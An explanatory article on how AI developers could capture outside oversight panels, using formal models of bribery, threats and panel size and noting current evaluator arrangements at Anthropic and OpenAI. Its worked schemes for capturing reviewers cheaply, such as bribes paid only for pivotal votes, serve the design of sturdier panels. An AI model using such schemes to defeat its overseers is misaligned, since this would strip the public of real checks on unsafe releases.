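# Panel size and the capture of AI oversight and audit panels

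## What oversight panels do and what it means to capture one

An AI oversight panel is a group of outside people or organisations that reviews an AI company's models or safety practices and then votes, certifies or reports. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, each let outside evaluators work inside the company. Groups like these are small, and their conclusions can greatly help or harm the company under review, so it matters whether they can resist pressure.

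Suppose a developer wants to release a new model but needs approval from a panel of five outsiders, some of whom have doubts. Would a panel of nine be harder to win over?

Four kinds of body now do this sort of work. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers with access to a developer's internal systems. For example, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, have hardware and office space at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Company oversight boards are standing groups that a company sets up to judge or advise on its decisions, such as Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Licensed auditors are firms that a government authorises to check developers against set rules. Expert panels are groups of specialists that a government or the United Nations appoints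 to assess evidence about AI.

### Capture, bribes and collusion

The worry that reviewers come to serve the people they review is much older than AI. American political scientists and historians described it in the 1950s and 1960s, and the economist George Stigler proposed an economic theory of it in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* explains that Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries try to buy from politicians. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth more to a firm than a subsidy, and a few firms with large stakes organise more easily than millions of voters with small ones. Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and its claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" went well beyond its evidence, which came from truck weight limits and occupational licensing in American states.

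Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say it occurs when an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By this definition, a panel that approves a dangerous model because its reviewers are rushed or mistaken has not been captured, even though the developer benefits. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under "weak" capture the public is still better off than with no regulation, whereas under "strong" capture it would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Similarly, a panel that a developer has steered away from the hardest questions may still find faults that nobody else would have found.

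An interested party captures a panel when it uses any inducement, threat or choice of members to get the panel to serve that party's interest instead of the panel's purpose. One such decision is enough. A bribe is anything of value that someone offers for a favourable act. The formal literature uses the word about as broadly; *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) counts gifts, future employment and campaign contributions alongside direct payments. Collusion is a hidden agreement, among members or between members and the developer, to depart from their duty. Members can collude without the developer, for instance by agreeing to skip the tedious tests and sign anyway. A developer can also capture a panel without collusion, by filling it with people who already share its view. The capture cost is the least total that an interested party must spend to get the decision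 it wants.

According to *Corporations and Regulators* (Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam, 2013), a corrupt deal is worth making when ΔB > t > ΔC. B is the company's gain from a favourable ruling, C is the sum that would compensate the regulator for the ruling's legal risk and its toll on reputation and conscience, t is the payment, and Δ is the amount by which the payment raises the probability of the ruling. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to a developer, and a lone reviewer would need $2 million to make up for the risk of approving it. If the payment guarantees an approval that would otherwise be refused (Δ = 1), any sum between $2 million and $1 billion leaves both of them better off. If it raises the probability of approval by only 0.1, the range is $200,000 to $100 million. The range is wide because B grows with the market while C stays on the scale of one person's career.

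Most ways of capturing a panel need not involve cash, and many are legal. A reviewer who depends on fees from the developer has a reason to want the next contract, and one who holds shares in the developer gains directly from the release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses both problems by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Future jobs are harder to rule out. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who was a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice president at a regulated company. They consider capture only plausible in that case.

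Access deserves more attention in AI than in most fields because an evaluator cannot test what the developer will not show. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes terms under which OpenAI pre-approves the employees who may talk freely with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These terms let OpenAI grant or withhold access, but they are not evidence that it trades access for mild findings.

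Threats can be cheaper than any of these inducements because, as Name-Correa and Yildirim point out, a developer never has to carry out a threat that works, whereas it does have to pay a successful bribe. Choosing who sits on the panel may cost even less and leave no trace, because the members only have to vote as they honestly see fit. Reuters reported that experts had raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which pick their own reviewers.

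### The five-member panel

In the release example, the five outsiders form a voting panel, meaning that they make one decision by counting votes. The panel size, n, is 5. The approval threshold, k, is the number of favourable votes the developer needs. Under simple majority k = 3, and under unanimity k = n = 5.

Of the k votes it needs, the developer has to win over only those it lacks. If two members of a five-member panel would approve the model anyway, the developer must persuade one of the three sceptics under majority rule. Under unanimity it must persuade all three, and any one of them can block the release.

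The effect of enlarging the panel to nine therefore depends on what happens to k, the number of votes the developer needs. Under majority rule, k rises from 3 to 5. If the charter instead specifies "three approvals" and nobody amends it, the developer still needs three votes but can seek them from nine people.

A pivotal member is one whose vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Under majority rule (k = 3), a member of the five-person panel is pivotal when exactly two of the other four approve. If all four approve, her vote makes no difference under majority rule, but she is pivotal under unanimity because the release fails without her approval. Every member is in this position when all five approve.

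Other panels do not vote. On a reporting panel, each member can publish a finding without the others' consent, so a developer that wants to hide a flaw must silence every member who has noticed it. On a panel of five, that could mean all five members, or just one if the flaw is subtle and nobody else has noticed it. Name-Correa and Yildirim draw a similar contrast between committees and newspapers: having many outlets protects against capture much as having many members does, but newspapers do not vote on what to publish.

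In practice, evaluators' publication rights fall between full freedom and none. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's planned access tiers need approval before they publish. METR, in the highest tier, can publish without a company veto, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes comparable terms for Apollo Research's six-person team at OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

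Those teams also show why a headcount can mislead. Six colleagues who share an employer and issue a joint report are closer to one independent member than to six. When panel members share ties or errors, the panel's effective number of members is the number of fully independent members who would supply the same information. For the five-member panel, it could be anything from one to five.

### What "more auditors" can mean

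People who call for "more auditors" may mean more members on one panel, more separate bodies that must all approve, or more auditors for the developer to choose from. A made-up example shows how much these differ. Suppose five reviewers can be bought for $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million, and the developer knows each price and pays exactly that. Then suppose the number of reviewers grows to nine, and the four newcomers either each cost more than any of the original five or each cost $1 million.

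| Arrangement | Five reviewers, priced 1 to 5 | Nine, newcomers priced 6 to 9 | Nine, newcomers priced 1 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One panel, simple majority | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Separate bodies, all must approve | 15 | 45 | 19 |
| Developer picks one auditor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several bodies must all approve a system, adding another can only make capture harder. If the developer picks its own auditor, adding another auditor to choose from never makes capture harder, and makes it easier if the new auditor is easier to capture than all the others. On a single panel that decides by majority, the effect depends on who joins. Expanding a panel from five members to nine can make a majority easier to capture if the four new members are easy to capture.

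Actual arrangements may not fit any of these rows. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. Each has its own assignment, so the four do not all vote on any one question. Apollo, for example, examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

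### Why nine might cost more than five, and why it might not

The argument for a larger panel is that the developer has to win over more people, and so has to pay more. Name-Correa and Yildirim build a theory of committees on this idea. In their theory, a committee may include members who know nothing that the others do not, purely because each has a decisive vote that an outsider would have to buy.

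On the other hand, each member of a larger panel may accept a smaller bribe because her vote matters less. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) argues that a group need not take more bribes to corrupt than an individual, contrary to common belief. Much depends on what a member loses by voting the wrong way. She may lose from a bad decision, but her vote causes that loss only if it is pivotal. She may also lose from casting a bad vote, through a troubled conscience or a damaged reputation, whatever the panel decides. Only the loss from the decision deters her less as the panel grows.

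Enlarging a panel dilutes each vote, which can lower the price of a bribe. A member who cares only about the outcome might give up $1 million to prevent a bad release. If she thinks each colleague is equally likely to approve or refuse, independently of the others, her vote decides the outcome with probability 6/16, or 37.5%, on a panel of five under majority rule. On a panel of nine, the probability is 70/256, or about 27%. The least she would accept for her vote therefore falls from $375,000 to about $273,000. The cost of buying a majority rises from $1.125 million for three votes to about $1.37 million for five, a much smaller proportional increase than in the number of votes.

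That calculation depends heavily on treating the other members' votes as coin tosses. A member who suspects that the developer has already approached her colleagues will not see their votes that way. If she is sure they will all approve, her vote changes nothing and her price drops towards zero, whether the panel has five members or nine. But if a single refusal would block the release, the same certainty makes her vote worth the full $1 million. Members' beliefs about one another may therefore matter more than the size of the panel.

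A higher capture cost also protects the public only if it comes near what the developer stands to gain. Albino and colleagues cite an estimate that American firms spent $282.7 million, or about $530,000 per member of Congress, lobbying for a 2004 tax law that saved them $62.5 billion. They accept that spreading control over more people raises the cost of capture, but doubt that even hundreds of regulators would raise it enough when the market is large. The example is weaker than it looks, since lobbying is not bribery and many legislators may have wanted the tax cut anyway. Even so, a developer's potential gain could far exceed the cost of capturing a panel of nine people who earn ordinary salaries.

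### What models, experiments and records can show

Researchers use formal models to work out what follows from assumptions about who can pay, what members want and what they know. They can prove that more members guarantee more protection only under some further condition, but they can't learn from a model how much it would cost to buy off an actual reviewer. In an experiment, they can change the size of a group and hold everything else fixed, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory, but the participants play for small sums and don't risk their careers. Simulations are easy to repeat at many sizes, but the results depend on how the simulated members are programmed to behave.

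Records of real oversight bodies have the stakes that experiments lack, but they are hard to interpret, partly because successful capture tends to stay hidden. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims capture: an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and industry action and intent that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift. Much famous evidence does not meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though later writers quoted it as proof of capture itself.

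Statistics can mislead in the same way. Stigler found stricter truck limits in states with shorter railroad hauls and attributed them to the influence of the railroads, which competed with trucks over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that densely populated states would have both shorter hauls and stronger safety reasons to keep heavy trucks off the road. Comparisons of large and small panels can mislead for a similar reason. If institutions appoint bigger panels where they expect more pressure, as Name-Correa and Yildirim say they should, big panels will handle a disproportionate share of the cases that attract bribes. They could then look more corrupt than small panels even if each added member reduces corruption.

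The evidence on AI panels is even thinner. Public documents and press reports describe who reviews whom, what access reviewers have and what they may publish, and most of these arrangements are only months old. No known study measures how often developers capture AI panels of different sizes. Any estimate of what a sixth or ninth member adds has to come from committees, courts, auditors and laboratory groups in other fields, and it applies only to the extent that AI panels resemble them.

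## Models in which a larger panel costs more to capture

A larger panel can be harder to capture because the developer must win over more members. Suppose that the developer needs a simple majority and captures each member independently with the same probability, p, whichever panel they sit on. If p is 0.2, the developer has a 0.058 probability of capturing at least three members of a five-member panel, and a 0.012 probability of capturing at least six members of an eleven-member panel.

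If p is 0.6, enlarging the panel instead raises the probability of capture from 0.683 to 0.753. The captured share of a large panel tends to be close to p, so the developer usually captures a majority if p is above one half and usually fails if p is below it. If the panel's decisions must be unanimous, adding members makes capture less likely at any p, because the developer has to capture every member.

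| Chance of capturing each member | 3 of 5 votes | 5 of 9 votes | 6 of 11 votes | 5 of 5 votes | 9 of 9 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | under 0.000001 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.753 | 0.078 | 0.010 |

Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, ran this calculation for paid juries that would check factual claims online. If 20% of the pool is corrupt, corrupt jurors control a jury of 11 with probability 1.16% and a jury of 21 with probability 0.096%. If 30% is corrupt, the probabilities are 7.8% and 2.6%. They also prove that the risk falls at least exponentially as the jury grows, provided that the corrupt share is below one half. This bound is too loose to be of much use for small panels. With five jurors and a 20% corrupt share, the bound is 41%, while the actual risk is about 6%. The calculation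 also assumes that jurors are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply when a developer picks its own reviewers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because the developer can choose corrupt ones.

Counting the members who must be captured doesn't account for how much a developer offers them. A larger offer raises the probability p of capturing each member, and could push it from 0.2 to above one half. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, includes a simple way to calculate the cost of bribery. On a panel with an odd number of jurors, n, a briber needs (n + 1)/2 of them and must pay each at least the fees she forgoes plus the penalty she incurs, so the total cost grows with the panel. If the losing side appeals every adverse ruling, the briber also has to win over each later panel. But the calculation uses the same price per juror regardless of panel size, so it leaves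 out the dilution of each vote on a larger panel.

### A bribe that depends on the outcome

Name-Correa and Yildirim derive the price from what members want. Their paper, which the journal *Public Choice* published in 2018, deals with any authority that appoints experts to judge an applicant's project. For an AI release, the authority could be a government and the applicant a developer. Events then run in this order:

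1. The government chooses the panel size, n, and the approval threshold, k. Each member costs it a small amount.
2. Every member learns s, the net value of the release to society. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between −S (the worst harm) and S (the greatest benefit).
3. The developer, which does not know s, privately offers each member a bribe, b, that it will pay only if the panel approves.
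4. The members vote secretly and at the same time. If at least k of them approve, the developer gains v and pays the bribes.

A member's payoff is s + αb if the panel approves and zero if it refuses. Her corruptibility, α (alpha), is the rate at which she trades society's interest for her own. A member with α = 25 values a dollar for herself as much as $25 for society. A member with α = 0 cares only about society, so bribes don't influence her. Each member knows her own α, but the developer knows only how α varies among experts and its average, μ.

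An honest member approves when s > 0. A member offered a bribe b approves when s + αb > 0. If α is 25 and the bribe is $10 million, she will approve a release that does up to $250 million of harm.

Her price doesn't fall on a larger panel, as it did in the coin-toss example, because her bribe depends on the panel's decision just as the harm does. Suppose that her colleagues supply the other votes with probability φ. If she approves, she gets s + αb with probability φ and nothing otherwise. If she refuses, she gets nothing. The expected harm and the expected bribe are both proportional to φ, so φ cancels out, and she approves whenever s + αb > 0. If the developer had promised to pay for her vote whatever the panel decided, only the expected harm would have shrunk.

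Unanimity is the best rule in this model. If a panel of nine with a threshold of five deters bribery, it must deter the developer from bribing just five members. A panel of five, all of whom must agree, would then deter bribery too, and the government would save the cost of four members. Unanimity also blocks a scheme that Dal Bó found for capturing a majority panel at no cost.

### When bribery stops paying

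Without a bribe, a lone reviewer approves half of all releases, because s is positive half the time. An extra dollar of bribe makes her accept up to α dollars more harm, which raises the probability of approval by α/2S. On average, this increase is worth μv/2S to the developer. The first dollar costs the developer about 50 cents, because the developer pays only when she approves. It is therefore not worth offering when μv/2S ≤ 1/2, which simplifies to μ ≤ S/v.

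On a panel that needs unanimity, the developer has to sway the least corruptible member, since she is the last to accept a harmful release. It doesn't know who she is, so it offers everyone the same sum, and only 1/n of the money reaches her. If μₙ is her average corruptibility on a panel of n, bribery does not pay when

μₙ/n ≤ S/v.

The best panel is the smallest one that meets this condition. Name-Correa and Yildirim point out that a larger panel lowers the left-hand side in two ways. The developer has to split each dollar among more people (the size effect), and the least corruptible of nine people is likely to be harder to bribe than the least corruptible of five (the composition effect).

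In their worked example, μ = 25 and v = S. If corruptibility follows an exponential distribution, most experts are less corruptible than average and a few are far more corruptible. The least corruptible member of a panel of n then has an average corruptibility of μₙ = 25/n, which is 5 on a panel of five. She gets a fifth of the money, and 5/5 = 1, so five members are enough. If all experts are equally corruptible, there is no composition effect, μₙ stays at 25, and the panel needs 25 members.

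The difference between 5 and 25 comes entirely from the chance of including someone very hard to bribe. An exponential distribution makes that chance high, since about 18% of experts have an α below 5 when the average is 25. If instead nobody's α is below 10, and α is exponentially distributed above that floor with the average still 25, the panel needs 12 members.

### The price of a release

If the worst release does $1 billion of harm and μ stays at 25, the required panel size depends on the developer's gain. Under the exponential distribution, the panel needs five members for a gain of $1 billion, eight for $2 billion, and ten for $4 billion. The required size grows with the square root of the gain. If all members are equally corruptible, it grows in proportion to the gain, from 25 to 50 to 100.

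The appendix to the paper also contains formulas for panels that do not need unanimity, with the developer paying equal bribes to as many members as it likes. They give the largest gain at which each panel still deters bribery:

| Votes needed | Corruptibility varies (exponential) | All members equally corruptible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | $40 million | $40 million |
| 3 of 5 | $255 million | $120 million |
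| 5 of 9 | $483 million | $200 million |
| 5 of 5 | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 9 of 9 | $3.24 billion | $360 million |

Expanding a majority panel from five members to nine raises the stake it can withstand by 67% to 89%. Keeping five members and requiring a unanimous vote raises it by at least as much. When some members are more corruptible than others, a five-member panel that requires all five votes withstands about twice the stake of a nine-member panel that requires five, because the developer can make offers to all nine and rely on the five most willing.

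A panel below the required size still does some good. Suppose all members are equally corruptible, approval must be unanimous, and the developer stands to gain $1 billion. With a panel of five, the developer's best offer is $40 million each, or $200 million in total, which secures approval for even the worst release. With a panel of nine, the best offer is about $36 million each, or $320 million in total, which secures approval for any release that does less than $889 million of harm. The four extra members thus make the developer spend 60% more but stop only the most harmful ninth of the bad releases. With a panel of 20, the best offer is $5 million each, and only releases that do less than $125 million of harm are approved.

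All these figures depend on μ = 25, a number that Name-Correa and Yildirim chose for illustration. The member in the earlier coin-toss example would give up $1 million to prevent a bad release. If that release would do $1 billion of harm, her α is 1,000. If α averages 1,000 and the developer stands to gain $1 billion, a unanimous panel needs 32 members under the exponential distribution, and 1,000 if all members are alike. If members cared only about themselves, no panel would be large enough. The condition is more useful for working out the direction of each factor's effect than for choosing a number of seats.

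### Hiding the members

Hiding who the reviewers are, like adding members, can make a developer spread its money thinly. Name-Correa and Yildirim consider a government that secretly appoints a single reviewer from a pool of N candidates. The developer doesn't know whom to bribe, and if it promises money to several candidates, all of them will claim it after an approval. Each dollar reaches the real reviewer with probability 1/N, so bribery is unprofitable if μ/N ≤ S/v. In the example with μ = 25 and v = S, one secret reviewer from a pool of 25 is as safe as a public panel of five under the exponential distribution, or a public panel of 25 if all experts are alike.

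Secrecy works less well with a smaller pool because the government is tempted to save money by quietly dropping members when nobody can see the panel and nobody is offering bribes. The developer foresees this and starts offering bribes again. In the exponential example, the government does best to publish a panel of five when the pool has five to eight candidates. With nine or more, it prefers secrecy, but until the pool reaches 25 it chooses randomly between two panel sizes and some bribery persists.

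Announcing the number of members but not their names avoids this problem. The developer knows the panel's size but still has to bribe the whole pool to be sure of reaching every member. A panel of four then deters bribery altogether if the pool has seven or eight candidates, a panel of three does if it has nine to 12, and a panel of two does if it has 13 to 24. However, the government has to be able to prove that it has kept to the announced number.

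Secrecy also fails if a member can prove to the developer that she is on the panel. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), a proposal for reversible payments on the Ethereum blockchain, describes a way of selecting judges meant to prevent this. Each judge learns that she was selected but not who the others are, and she can't prove her selection to anyone as long as she follows the protocol honestly. Only after all the judges have voted is the full list published, with a proof that the right people voted. The scheme makes bribery harder but not impossible, partly because a judge who wants a bribe has a reason to deviate from the protocol.

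A panel can hide its members' votes whether or not it hides who they are. In the voting system in *Accord*, jurors submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them later, so that outsiders can't read the votes before then and jurors can't copy one another. A corrupt juror can still prove how she voted by giving the briber her vote and the random value that scrambled it. The briber could then pay for her vote instead of the outcome, and if she also cares about the outcome, her price would again fall as the panel grows.

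AI reviewers often cannot be anonymous. The six METR employees with office space at Anthropic, for example, cannot hide their identities from the company. Anonymity seems more feasible for an expert panel that reads a written safety case, if a government draws a few members from a long list and the developer cannot guess who they are from the questions they ask.

### Making approvals costly to defend

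A panel can also make members explain themselves. Name-Correa and Yildirim suppose that a member who approves a harmful release has to justify her vote, and that the effort grows with the harm, at a rate of c for each dollar. Approving a release that does $100 million of harm then costs her (1 + c) × $100 million instead of $100 million, in the units in which she weighs harm. This has the same effect as dividing everyone's corruptibility by 1 + c, so the condition becomes

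μₙ/n × 1/(1 + c) ≤ S/v.

In the exponential example, c = 3 lowers the required panel from five members to three, and c = 24 lowers it to one. If all members are equally corruptible, c = 3 lowers it from 25 to seven. Requiring the justification before the result is known works even better, because a member who writes a misleading report may then get no bribe for it if a colleague refuses.

Requiring written reasons is one of the paper's more practical ideas, because a government can do it without finding more experts. It assumes that a bad release is harder to defend than a good one. That seems reasonable when other specialists can check the report against test results, but much less so when the developer can redact the evidence. A captured member could also write a vague report at little risk to herself, unless the rules specify what a report must contain.

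### Threats and rival applicants

Threats increase the required panel size, and they cost the developer nothing if they work. If the developer could credibly spend up to T on retaliation, the condition becomes μₙ/n ≤ S/(v + T), as if its stake had grown by T. For a developer that stands to gain $1 billion and could spend $500 million on retaliation, the required panel grows from five to seven under the exponential distribution, and from 25 to 38 if all members are alike. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that the developer will either threaten as much as it credibly can or not at all. Where experts are scarce, Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest spending money on protecting members, as courts do when they sequester a jury, instead of adding more.

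Competition also raises the required size if the panel can approve only one of several applicants. With equally corruptible members, and v = S as before, the panel needs 25 members for one applicant, 34 for two and 43 for three. This could matter for a panel that awards a government contract to one of several AI developers. It does not apply to a panel that considers each release separately, because approving one developer's release does not prevent it from approving another's.

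### A developer that knows its model is unsafe

In the basic model, the developer doesn't know whether its release is harmful. It therefore wastes money by offering bribes for good releases, which would have passed anyway, and this waste is a large part of why bribery is unprofitable. Real developers test their own models and will often know more than the panel.

Name-Correa and Yildirim let the developer learn s before it makes any offers. It then offers nothing for a good release, but it has little to lose by offering bribes for a harmful one, since an honest panel would certainly refuse and the developer pays only if the bribe works. In the exponential example, with $1 billion at stake for the developer, the panel of five no longer deters bribery. If the developer knows its release will do $100 million of harm, its best offer to a panel of five is about $270 million in total, which wins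 approval 69% of the time. With a panel of nine, its best offer is about $430 million, which wins approval 47% of the time. For a release that does $1 billion of harm, the approval rate is 20% with five members and 2% with nine.

So a larger panel also protects against a developer who knows s, especially when the harm is great. It makes bribes fail more often, but the developer will still offer them. If the developer can learn s cheaply enough, the paper's advice is to appoint every expert in the pool. The alternative is to make s hard to learn, for example by keeping the criteria confidential until the panel meets. An AI panel could keep some of its tests secret, but it could hardly know more than the developer about how the model was built and how it behaves.

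### How far the assumptions carry

Name-Correa and Yildirim assume that the developer offers every member the same bribe. They prove that this is its best strategy under unanimity for a class of distributions that includes the exponential and the uniform, but only if it cannot tell the members apart. Suppose it can, and five members have corruptibilities of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50. If the developer uses equal bribes to win approval for a release that does $100 million of harm, it must offer each member the $20 million that the least corruptible one requires, for a total of $100 million. With individual bribes, it pays $20 million, $10 million, $5 million, $2.5 million and $2 million, for a total of $39.5 million. Adding another highly corruptible member then costs the developer very little. Embedded evaluators may be vulnerable to individual bribes, since people who share an office with a developer's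 staff for months will reveal a good deal about what they want.

The composition effect also depends on members' corruptibility varying independently. Colleagues from one firm may all depend on the same contract, and a developer that chooses the panel can leave out the people who would be hardest to bribe. Either problem raises the required panel size from the exponential figure towards the much larger figure for identical members, or beyond it.

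The most doubtful assumption is that every member knows s exactly and at no cost. Under this assumption, requiring unanimity has no downside in the model, because no member ever blocks a good release through an honest mistake. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Safety Nets against Corruption*, drop the assumption for an institution with one or two reviewers, each of whom receives a signal about the case that may be wrong.

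Suppose that each reading is right 90% of the time and that a correct decision is worth $1 million to each reviewer. A lone reviewer with an unfavourable reading will approve for $800,000. If two reviewers must both approve, the developer has to pay $1.6 million in total. If either one can approve alone, the developer needs to pay only one of them, but she charges about $976,000, because her vote matters only when her colleague also has an unfavourable reading.

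Unanimity protects the panel, but it also leaves one reviewer's information unused. When both reviewers must approve, each knows that her vote matters only if her colleague is in favour, and in this model one favourable reading is enough to justify approval. One reviewer therefore approves whatever she has found, and the decision depends only on the other's reading. The loss is slight with two reviewers, because a second reading can at most contradict the first and produce a tie, but the institution would still rather use both.

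In this example, the better rule depends on the developer's stake. Up to about $2.4 million, letting either reviewer approve is better, because nobody offers bribes and the institution uses both readings. Between $2.4 million and $3.2 million, requiring both approvals is better, because only that rule still deters bribery. This middle range disappears if readings are right less than about 82% of the time. Above $3.2 million, the developer buys the decision under either rule, so a second reviewer who cares this much about the outcome would not stop a developer with $1 billion at stake.

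## Models in which extra members do not raise the price

In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, the developer pays for the panel's decision, so it must give every member it needs enough to outweigh the harm. If the developer can instead reward members based on how they and their colleagues vote, extra members may not raise the price. In some models, a panel is even cheaper to capture than a single reviewer.

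### The three neighbours

Dal Bó begins with a builder who wants to buy a green area owned by three neighbours and cover it with houses. The builder offers a very low price. Suppose each neighbour would lose $100,000 if the sale went through. They vote at the same time, and the sale needs two votes to pass.

The builder makes the same offer to each of them. If she votes yes along with exactly one other neighbour, he will pay her $101,000. Otherwise he will pay her nothing. The offer covers her loss only when her vote is pivotal, and her position is then as follows:

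| How her two neighbours vote | She votes no | She votes yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | +$1,000 |
| Both yes | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

Voting yes never leaves a neighbour worse off, and in one case it leaves her better off. All three neighbours reason this way and vote yes. The builder needs only two votes, so no vote is pivotal and he owes nothing. The neighbours lose $300,000 between them, although any one with sole authority over the land would have demanded $100,000.

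The neighbours might see this coming and promise each other to vote no. The builder can break up the agreement by adding a dollar for every yes vote, pivotal or not. Each neighbour then does better by voting yes whatever the others do, and since nobody can enforce the promise, it won't hold. The land costs him an extra $3.

The scheme works on a panel of any size unless the rule is unanimity. If the threshold is k, the developer makes the offer to at least k + 1 members, so that none of them is pivotal when they all accept. Under majority rule, the developer needs to make the offer to four members of a five-member panel and to six members of a nine-member panel. The price is zero in both cases.

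Raising what members lose from a bad decision doesn't help either. Dal Bó imagines a president who threatens to fire a regulator for approving bad projects. A lone regulator would want compensation for her lost salary before she gave in. If the president makes the same threat to a committee, the briber promises to cover the salaries of pivotal members but never has to pay them.

On a real panel, this intricate offer could take the form of a loose understanding that the developer will reward any member whose vote turns out to be decisive.

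### What defeats the offer

Under unanimity every approving vote is pivotal, so the builder has to pay all three neighbours, just over $300,000 in total. A lower threshold can also prevent free capture if some members refuse all bribes. Dal Bó notes that if a fraction f of the members is incorruptible, a threshold of 1 − f is enough. On a panel of five with one incorruptible member, for example, requiring four votes makes each of the other four pivotal.

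The scheme also depends on the briber being able to reward decisive votes differently from others, which Dal Bó names as a key condition in the published version of the article. If the builder learns only whether the sale went through, he has to promise two neighbours slightly more than $100,000 each. He pays almost the same if he sees the votes but can offer only a flat sum for each yes. In both cases the cost on a panel of n members is about (n + 1)/2 times one member's loss, or three losses for a panel of five and five for a panel of nine, so extra members raise the price again.

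Members must also believe the promise. Dal Bó assumes the briber keeps its word, which a company that deals with one committee after another has reason to do. Members might still ignore public promises that add up to more than the briber stands to gain. Even then, the builder can win for almost nothing if his gain exceeds the combined losses of any two neighbours.

This is weak protection against a rich developer. On a nine-member panel whose members would each lose $1 million, the most the developer could owe on its pivotal promises is a little over $5 million, if exactly five members approved. A developer with $1 billion at stake could easily promise that much. Dal Bó notes that a briber with a reputation for wealth may, paradoxically, pay less, because members believe its larger promises and so vote in a way that makes those promises worthless.

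The neighbours can protect themselves if they can sign binding contracts with one another before the builder arrives. Suppose the contracts require anyone who votes yes to pay $500,000 to each colleague who votes no. The builder's cheapest plan is then to buy two votes for about $1.1 million each, because each seller needs compensation for the bad sale and for the $1 million at stake in her contract. Such contracts need members who can afford the payments and someone to enforce them, and few expert panels have either.

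A less burdensome remedy is to let members switch to a unanimity rule by secret ballot after they have heard the offers. If the switch needs all three votes, the builder can block it by compensating one neighbour, so the price of capturing the panel is only about $100,000. The price rises to about $200,000 if a simple majority can make the switch, and to about $300,000 if any one member can. The last version gives every member a veto over projects that the others rightly want, which is why Dal Bó doubts that a real committee with mixed preferences could work that way.

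### When members don't know one another's losses

In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), a vote buyer publicly offers chosen members a fixed sum for voting yes. The payment cannot depend on how colleagues vote or what the panel decides. Each member knows her own loss from approval but not her colleagues' losses, which are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where one unit could be $1 million. The buyer wants to be certain of approval, even if members coordinate on the voting pattern that is worst for the buyer.

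Bribing a lone reviewer costs 1, since the buyer has to allow for the greatest possible loss. On a panel of three with a threshold of two, the buyer could bribe just two members. If one is sure to accept, the other's vote decides the outcome, so each needs a bribe of 1, for a total of 2.

Bribing all three costs less than half as much. Suppose members accept when their losses are below some cutoff, v. A member's vote is pivotal if exactly one of her two colleagues accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This expected loss peaks at 8/27, or about 0.296, when v = 2/3. Any larger bribe exceeds the expected loss at every cutoff, so every member accepts. Three bribes of 8/27 total 8/9, which is less than the price of a lone reviewer.

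Resistance breaks down in steps. At a price of 0.3, anyone who would lose less than 0.3 accepts even if she is certain that her vote is pivotal. Every member can work this out, so none of them can believe that her own vote is pivotal with a probability above 0.7. Anyone who would lose less than 0.43 (0.3 divided by 0.7) therefore accepts. That lowers the maximum probability again, so anyone who would lose less than 0.53 also accepts, and the process continues until nobody refuses.

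For larger panels with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the buyer's best strategy is to bribe every member. If k of the n members must approve, the total cost is k times the probability that exactly k approve when each does so with probability k/n. On a panel of five with a threshold of three, that probability is 34.6%, and the cost is 3 × 0.346 = 1.04. The three-member row below comes from the paper, and the other rows apply its formula to different panels.

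| Votes needed | Total cost | Cost per member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 7 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| 5 of 9 | 1.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 9 | 3.12 | 0.35 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

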